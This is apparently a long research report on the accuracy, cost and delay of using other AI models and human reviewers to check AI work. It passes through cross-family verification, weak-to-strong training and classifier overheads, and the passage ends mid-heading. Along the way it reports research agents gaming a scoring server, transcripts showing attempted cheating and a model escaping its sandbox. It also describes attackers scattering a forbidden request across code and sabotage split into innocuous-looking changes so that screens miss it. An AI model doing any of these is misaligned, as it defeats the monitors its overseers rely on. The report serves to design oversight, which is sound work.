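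The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test and wrong on about 9% of those. If they had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

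Choosing judges from different families didn't help much. Two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, but the highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes. Seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have been worth about 2.1, so these seven were more correlated on average than the full panel. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

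Some of these "errors" were probably reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain the overlap, because the same nine judges were worth about two effective votes on a test with clear right answers. Human panels did better on the sentence tasks, at an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That estimate may be somewhat high, because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and their own majority set the answer key.

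A different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" and found that errors were also correlated between the two kinds of judge.

### When the checker reads another model's answer

The evidence so far mostly concerns models that answer or judge the same questions side by side. Developers often want one model to check what another has written, and using a checker from a different model family seems to matter more for that task.

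Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. One model solved each problem and another judged the solution. The main comparison of checkers used 21 of the models, from four families. Lu and colleagues measured each pairing by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is roughly the improvement a developer would get by having the solver retry until the checker accepts an answer.

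Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

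Some of the cross-family advantage may arise because a strong checker is paired with many weaker solvers from other families, and weaker solvers' errors are easier to catch. This probably does not explain all of the advantage, because the solvers from the checker's own family also include smaller models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, controlled for this problem. It hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers in general accepted each model's errors. Every checker was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. This is good evidence against self-checking, but it doesn't show whether checkers also favor wrong answers from sibling models.

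### Why changing family barely helped in another study

Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from changing model families. They tested 15 open models from five families on fixed statements from five datasets, including statements about simple facts, common misconceptions and whether a film review was positive. With the probe used in the example above, changing family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

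One reason is the trade-off in the formula. Two of the families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Leaving them out improved the cross-family results by about one point with the first probe and not at all with the second. The choice of individual models mattered far more. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

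Accuracy had a clearer effect. Using the first probe to read models' internal activity, instead of taking their yes-or-no answers, cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Of that 4.2-point drop, 3.9 points came from the p₁p₂ part of the formula, because the probes made fewer errors, and only 0.3 points came from less overlap between errors.

The two studies tested different situations, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' findings. Lu and colleagues' checkers read a solution that a model had produced, so a checker could be misled by reasoning that resembled its own. Gorbett and colleagues tested claims that neither model had written. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, and that this remains to be tested.

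False agreement counts only the false claims that both judges accept. Verifier gain compares accepted answers with all answers, so it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepts and how often the solver was right.

The tasks differed too. Lu and colleagues saw the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking can be easier than solving, and their checkers reasoned before deciding. Gorbett and colleagues turned reasoning off and used statements that a model mostly either knows or can find in a short passage.

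### A strong relative or a weaker stranger

A developer grading solutions from a model it is training is in the situation Lu and colleagues studied, so it has good reason to use a checker from another model family. A developer using two models to vet material that neither wrote, such as training environments bought from a supplier, is closer to Gorbett and colleagues' tests. It should probably choose the more accurate checker and treat a difference in family as a small bonus.

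Neither study provides much support for using a far weaker checker from a different model family. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the models that were better at solving problems were also more useful for checking models from other families.

When the alternative is running the same model again, rather than using a related model, a different model can be even less accurate and still catch more errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. These correlations come from answering questions, so they are only a rough guide to how models judge claims. If they did carry over, two runs of a checker that accepts 10% of false claims would both accept about 8.2% of them. A different model used for the second check could accept up to about 26%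 of false claims on its own before the two checkers together let through more than the two runs did.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something close to this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in a fresh session, without seeing the original conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, also reviewed them.

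Two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors on which Song could compare them, against 82. That difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a good reviewer, not because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model, but it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work on a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided.

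The experiment was small, and the result for two Claude reviews varied from 30.0% to 42.7% depending on which runs Song paired. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

The type of work also seemed to matter. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on its own code, but much lower on its own tutorials. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

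A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because it hadn't learned about it. An older model checking a newer one seems especially likely to make this mistake.

A developer can also make a related model a more useful checker by giving it a different job from the model that did the work. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why an unchanged model can catch its own errors. The checker can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate the differences. It can concentrate on one claim, look up a source or redo a calculation, and follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. This kind of evidence can expose a mistake that the model would repeat if it only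 reread its answer, but it won't help if the checker never questions the claim.

### One good checker or several different ones

The case for mixing models is strongest when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared several answers from the best single model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and scored higher in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated.

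Differences between models also seem to help when one learns from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones already trained on the task, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where student and teacher differed most. This link was much weaker, though still present, once the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between student and teacher.

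Average accuracy also tells us little about a rare fault that every copy of a model shares. If one copy has learned to hide its misbehaviour, the others probably have too, and a closely related model may have picked up the same habit from similar training. A model from another company might flag misbehaviour that all of these models let pass, even if it is worse on ordinary cases. None of the experiments above tests this possibility directly.

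The objection is that a developer would usually do better to put its effort into one good checker. When Chen tested every trio from a pool of 15 models, majority voting was less accurate than the trio's best member by 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open models as monitors and found that no panel chosen partly for its diversity beat the best single monitor on new data. Weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes, so choosing monitors that disagreed tended to favor those that made more errors.

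*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead proposes that developers choose each new model in a group by how much information it adds. But it also explains mathematically why adding more correlated models may stop reducing errors.

Much of this dispute depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Chen and Kohli used votes, and Jha averaged the monitors' scores, so a poor judge could cancel out a good one. A developer can instead investigate anything that any checker flags, which is how Song counted errors. A weak checker from a different model then can't hide a fault that another checker flagged, and it may find more, but it also raises false alarms that take time to investigate. There may be many false alarms. Only about 29% of GPT-5.4's comments in Song's experiment matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have pointed to real errors that nobody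 had planted. A developer with limited time to follow up flags might therefore find more faults with one accurate checker.

Some errors may escape every available model. Chen had 67 models from 21 providers answer questions from a mathematics benchmark, and all of them got the same 17 out of 330 wrong. No way of picking among their answers could have produced a correct one. The correlations between pairs of models had suggested that this would happen on about 2% of questions, but it happened on 5%. (A checker isn't bound by this limit in the same way, since it can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.)

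A developer should therefore test how often its particular checkers fail on the same items, ideally using work with known faults. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, because at least one of the statements is false.

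After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreements, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The better a checker is at avoiding contradictions, the more of its shared errors the test will miss.

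## What do other AI checkers cost in capability, computing and delay?

Running another model as a checker takes computing power and can delay work. A checker that only flags work for someone to review doesn't reduce the checked model's abilities. But if the developer trains a model on a weaker checker's verdicts, the model can pick up that checker's limitations.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's judgements

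Researchers measure this loss with the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose a weak model scores 60 on a task, and a strong model would score 90 if the developer trained it on correct answers. The developer has no correct answers, so it trains the strong model on the weak model's answers and gets a score of 75. The gap between the two models was 30 points and training recovered 15 of them:

PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

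A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a value of 1 means that having a weak teacher didn't lower the strong model's performance at all. In the example, it lowered performance by 15 points.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. They trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

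It's odd that GPT-4 recovered anything, because this training rewards a model for copying its teacher, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already knows most of what it needs, so it only has to learn from the labels which task to do. Larger students did copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher now performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. That is impressive for such a weak teacher, but a developer that had paid to train GPT-4 would still lose roughly all of its improvement over GPT-3.5.

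The results were much worse on reward modeling, the task closest to what a checker does. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. The larger student models recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was only a little smaller. When the teacher was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered around 5 percentage points more of the gap, but the developer would need correct answers to know when to stop.

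Later work gives mixed guidance on how to do better. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI found that only the confidence method showed "possible signs" of helping consistently. Goel and colleagues found that students gained most from dissimilar teachers. They estimate that a student that also learned everything its teacher knew could reach 89.2% accuracy in their tests, compared with 86.3% from training on correct answers alone.

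In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, searched for better methods. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a PGR score for any idea it tried. The student and teacher were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

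With the agents' best method, the strong model lost almost no capability from having a weak teacher on the chat tasks where they found the method, but its PGR was only 0.47 on coding, compared with 0.94 on mathematics. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though this was a single early trial with a simple scoring method. The agents also had a server that could compare every idea with the correct answers, which a developer who really needed a weak teacher would not have.

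A weaker model can also help train a stronger one without grading it. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 proposed training methods and data, and benchmarks measured whether they worked. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training process, closed 72%.

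Sonnet 5's weaker judgement mattered less here because it didn't decide what counted as success. Anthropic says it chose tasks like this partly because errors can go unnoticed when a fallible human judges the results. The experiment is less informative about lost capability. Anthropic rejected methods that harmed a limited set of abilities it had chosen in advance, so it could have missed damage to other abilities.

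### Why a weak grader invites reward hacking

A grader's mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks, which a developer needs to make a frontier model better. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On tasks the model gets right half the time, about 5% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. On tasks it gets right 1% of the time, the grader rewards that 1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%, so about 83% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

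The 5% is also likely to rise during training. If the grader accepts some type of wrong answer, the model will learn to produce more of it, so the grader's error rate on the model's work rises even though the grader hasn't changed. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part. Burns and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted people's preferences but did not train a chatbot against them, so their 10% figure doesn't include any further loss from reward hacking.

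Anthropic's agents tried to game even a simple numerical score. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another had to get a model to predict whether code was correct, and found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both.

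In the later experiments, Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and found attempted cheating in 39 of them. Most of the agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the model was largely checking other instances of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning.

A developer can avoid much of this damage by keeping at least one checker's verdicts out of training. The model then gets no reward for fooling that checker, although some of the pressure to fool it returns if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes the check. The main remaining burden is running the checker.

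### What it costs to read everything

A rough formula for the extra computing is

overhead = share of work checked × checker tokens per token produced × price ratio.

The price ratio is the checker's price per token divided by the checked model's. A checker that reads everything once at a tenth of the price adds 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 10%, to the cost. If it reads only a random quarter of the work, it adds 2.5%.

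Reading is cheaper than writing. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, as it stood in early October 2026, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one with the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a million tokens for $20, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a million for $1, so having Haiku read everything that Opus writes adds 5%. Having Opus read its own output adds 20%. The bill rises quickly if the checker thinks at length before deciding. If Opus writes one token of reasoning for every two that it reads, the overhead goes from 20% to 70%. (These are customers' prices. A developer running its own models pays for computing without the profit margin, and the proportions may differ.)

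Agents give a checker more to read. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models, records that the model read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million during the firm's main set of tests, or about 31 tokens read for each one written. Many of the tokens read were probably the same text, which an agent rereads at each step, but others would have been files and search results that a checker might also need. A checker can therefore use well over one token for each token the agent writes. The relative overhead rises less steeply than that ratio, because the agent's own bill also includes all that reading.

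Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that block requests such as those for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they protect and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

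The simple formula gives a similar result. Anthropic estimates that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25%. Haiku 3.5's list price is 27% of the price of Claude Sonnet 4, a later Sonnet model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the cost down sharply. They compared four designs:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
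|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for flagged cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they use 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute the large classifier would need to read everything. Moving to a newer classifier with a more efficient system around it saved even more, accounting for a factor of three in the 5.4-fold saving between the second and third designs.

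The last design starts with a probe, which reuses internal activity the checked model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate checker with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, which accounts for nearly all of the computing the design still needs.

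Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first version. The drop slightly overstates the progress, because Opus 4 costs several times as much to run as the models the first version guarded, so the same checker adds a smaller percentage. But most of the saving is real, and people trying to break the system found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in the earlier designs.

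The computing needed for other kinds of checking may not fall as low. These classifiers look for a narrow range of content, and Anthropic can generate as many examples as it wants. Sabotage in an agent's code is harder to define, and there are far fewer real cases to train a checker on. OpenAI's agent monitoring also reserves its more compute-intensive checks for suspicious cases, yet its overhead is around 20%. Probes also require access to the checked model's internals, so a developer can't have an outside company run them without giving it the model.

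A developer may also need more computing to run the checked model. If the developer switches to a smaller model that reasons for longer, so that it is easier to monitor, OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax."

The size of this tax depends on the models' relative prices and on how many more tokens the smaller model needs. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Sol could therefore use 2.5 times as many tokens for the same money. If it needed three times as many to match Astra on some task, the tax would be 20%. On harder tasks it might not match Astra at all, since it scored 6 points lower on Artificial Analysis's general index. The tax applies to every answer, and customers would notice the longer wait.

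### What a model one step behind costs and lacks

An older checker can cost more than a newer one. Anthropic charges less for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than it did for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The much older Claude Opus 4.1 costs nearly twice as much per token as Fable 5.2. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
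| Price per million tokens, read / written | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 | $4 / $20 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% |

A developer that kept Fable 5.1 to check Fable 5.2 would pay 25% more per token than for Fable 5.2, for a model that does worse on every test in the table. Opus 5.5 is a better choice because it costs half as much as Fable 5.2 and beats Fable 5.1 on every test. The main remaining reason to prefer Fable 5.1 would be that it makes different mistakes from Fable 5.2, which is doubtful because the two models are from the same family.

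The ability a developer gives up varies a lot by task. Opus 5.5 is only 2 points behind Fable 5.2 at operating a computer, but completes about half as many of the freelance projects. It might therefore be a good checker for short computer tasks but a poor one for long projects. These tests measure how well a model does the work, not how well it checks it, but the two abilities tend to go together on all but the easiest and hardest problems.

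Prices per token can also mislead, because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task. GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices as Fable 5.1 and tied with it on Artificial Analysis's general index, but cost only about 40% as much per task. A developer should therefore measure the cost per completed check.

A developer that can tolerate a slightly weaker checker can apparently halve its bill. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* reports scores of 53 for Fable 5.1 and 51 for Opus 5 at the highest level of effort. At the lowest level, Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 per task and Opus 5 cost $1.10, so no single setting offers both the reported score and the reported cost.

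### Checks that block an action and checks made afterwards

If each action has to wait for a check, the checker's speed matters as much as its price. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 3.3 seconds to begin its answer at low effort and 267 seconds at maximum effort. If an agent took 200 actions and each check took about as long, low effort would add 11 minutes to the job and maximum effort almost 15 hours. A real check might be quicker than answering a test question, but a developer could hardly run a frontier model at maximum effort before every action.

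Chat is easier because the checker can work while the model writes. Sharma and colleagues' classifier scores an answer token by token and cuts it off when the score crosses a threshold, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. The cut-off has to be immediate. A bug in an early version let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the content.

Blocking checks also use more computing, because the checker needs the earlier context each time. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each of 50 steps, a checker that reads the finished record once reads 100,000 tokens. A checker that rereads the record before every action reads 2.55 million.

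For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic discounts rereading recently stored text by 90% and batches of work that can wait by 50%. At these prices, a checker that reads before every action costs about $0.37, and one that reads once afterwards costs $0.05. Developers can also pay twice the price for Anthropic's fast mode, which makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast.

Checking afterwards works for training environments and training records, as long as the check finishes before the model trains on them. It doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. A developer can let an agent take reversible steps while the checker catches up, and hold only the irreversible ones until they have been checked.

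Anthropic combined both approaches in its later experiments with research agents. A monitor read each proposed method before the agents could run it, and Opus 4.8 searched the transcripts for cheating. A few minutes' wait for approval adds little to an experiment that takes hours, but it is too long for an agent that issues a command every few seconds. A false alarm may stop such an agent for much longer if a person has to clear it.

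### Can a developer concentrate the cost on a few actions?

A developer may not have to run its most computing-intensive checks on every action. If a check uses 100 times as much computing as the action it examines, and the developer applies it to 0.1% of actions, it adds only 0.001 × 100, or 10%, to the total. That much computing per check could run several strong models from different companies, each investigating the action at length.

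The difficulty is that someone has to pick out the right 0.1%. Suppose 0.1% of actions really are dangerous, and a cheap screen catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It then sends on

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of all actions, and nine-tenths of these are harmless. At 100 times the cost, the overhead is 109%, not 10%. To get back to 10%, the screen would have to raise false alarms on only about 0.01% of harmless actions. Anthropic's probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, which works because the next checker is a small model. With a checker that cost 100 times as much as the original work, the overhead would be 550%.

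The screen also limits what the whole system can catch, because the 10% of dangerous actions that the screen misses never reach the second checker, however good that checker is. A model or person trying to get past the screen can break a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a program and then asked the model to put it back together. An agent might spread sabotage over many ordinary changes to a codebase, none of which would justify a second check by itself.

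Concentrating checks on risky actions is more convincing when the developer defines those actions by what they affect. The developer could require the resource-intensive check for any action that touches the model's weights, changes the monitoring system or sends code to production. No classifier then has to judge whether such an action looks suspicious. Banks do something similar when they require a second signature on every large transfer, even those that look normal.

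Much of the burden then shifts to engineers. They must find every route to the weights and close all but the guarded one, and agents are good at finding routes that people miss, as Fable 5.1 did with its sandbox. The list of sensitive actions must also stay short. If agents change production code all day, those changes alone could exceed 0.1% of their actions.

None of this helps much when faults are common. With half of its computer-use environments flawed, Anthropic would multiply their total cost by about 50 if it spent 100 times the cost of an environment on each flawed one, even if it already knew which ones were flawed. It makes more sense to run a moderately priced check on every environment and save the expensive investigation for the ones the model will train on most.

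### What it takes to use a rival's model

Price is not the main obstacle to using a rival's model. At late-2026 list prices, OpenAI could have Fable 5.2 read everything GPT-6 Astra writes for $8 per million tokens, about 16% of the $50 that Astra's output costs. Any reasoning Fable did would cost extra. A developer would still pay less to use its own models, because it doesn't charge itself a profit margin.

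Confidentiality is harder to resolve. The rival's system has to read what an unreleased model writes in order to check it, and has to read the tasks in training environments in order to vet them. Both would reveal to a competitor a good deal about how the developer trains its models. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Eligible customers can currently use Fable 5.2 without this retention, and Anthropic plans a version of the monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. That would reduce exposure, though a developer may still hesitate to send its most valuable data through a competitor's model.

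Terms of use can also restrict using a rival's model as a checker. AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing model. Using a rival model's verdicts as a training reward comes close to breaking that rule, but using them to decide which transcripts a person should read is easier to defend. A developer would be wise to get explicit permission in either case, though the rival could later withdraw it.

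A rival's safeguards may also interfere with the checking. Anthropic's safeguards flag many cybersecurity and biology questions sent to Fable 5.2, and in most of Anthropic's applications a weaker Opus model then answers them. Outside evaluators encountered an earlier form of this with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

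A developer using Fable as a checker would have gaps where mistakes could be most serious, such as in environments that teach hacking skills. The developer might also credit Fable with verdicts that came from Opus. Anthropic has programmes that adjust the safeguards for verified security and biology teams, but a competitor would have to apply to join.

Access to a rival's model may not be reliable either. Anthropic has apologised to customers for a period when Fable 5 was unavailable. If a developer's training run depended on a rival's grader, a similar interruption would stop the run or leave it unchecked. The developer could avoid the interruptions, the safeguards and most of the confidentiality problem by running an open model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines, but it would have to accept whatever accuracy the best open model offers.

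The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties because it was limited. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, so neither had to reveal an unfinished model or its training data. A similar exchange could give developers an outside opinion on each new model, but only after release. Vetting environments or monitoring a model during training would require an arrangement lasting months and covering material both companies normally keep secret.

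## How much does human review slow development?

A developer that relies on its own staff to review work avoids the confidentiality problems of using a rival's model, and human judges' errors seem to overlap less than AI judges' do. But people don't read faster when there is more to review, so the delay depends on how much of the work they have to see and whether the developer waits when they fall behind.

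### More code than people can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude's share had passed 90% by September and that productivity had risen 45-fold. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code overstates the real gain. Line counts are a fairer measure of the burden on reviewers, who have to read all of the code to review it properly.

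In January, Fortune (2026) quoted the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying he had shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before merging it. If each took ten minutes to review, the first day's 27 would take a colleague four and a half hours.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude produces. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past Anthropic's engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai, so it would have added something to human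 review but still missed most of them.

People also seem to review less where agents do more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that rate has hardly changed since early 2024. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% to under 30%. These contributors evidently got less review even before they had agents. A company may also treat its private training code more carefully than its public projects.

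### What happened when one company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for other influences, it also compared them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

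The company roughly met its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. He et al. attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The changes were longer too, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed a great deal:

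| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The fall from 39% to 21% doesn't mean that people did less careful reviewing in total. Because volume had tripled, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Careful review grew with the number of people, and the rest of the extra work went to AI or got a quick approval. (Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, which the records can't show.)

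Careful review also got slower. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours to go from the first commit (saved change) to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because the company sent fewer of them through careful review.

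Faster merging did not obviously lower quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues did not measure defects that nobody reversed, service incidents or how easy the code was to maintain. The flat reversal rate could mean that quality held up, or that fewer people looked closely enough to find faults. AI developers have more reason to worry about the second possibility, because a training environment can reward cheating without crashing anything, and nobody may notice that it needs fixing.

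### Writing more code without releasing much more software

Most of the extra code that AI helps write doesn't lead to extra releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

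Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output at one stage and human effort at the next. A value near zero means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. If code and human effort have equal weight, for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

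output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

with everything starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more.

The difference between 180% and 30% can't be attributed to review alone, however, because someone also has to decide what is worth releasing, and demand may be limited. The same researchers found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use, which would include the systems that train AI models.

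A developer faces the full delay from human review only if it insists on that review. The company in He et al.'s study kept its output from being delayed by doing less review, and its merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

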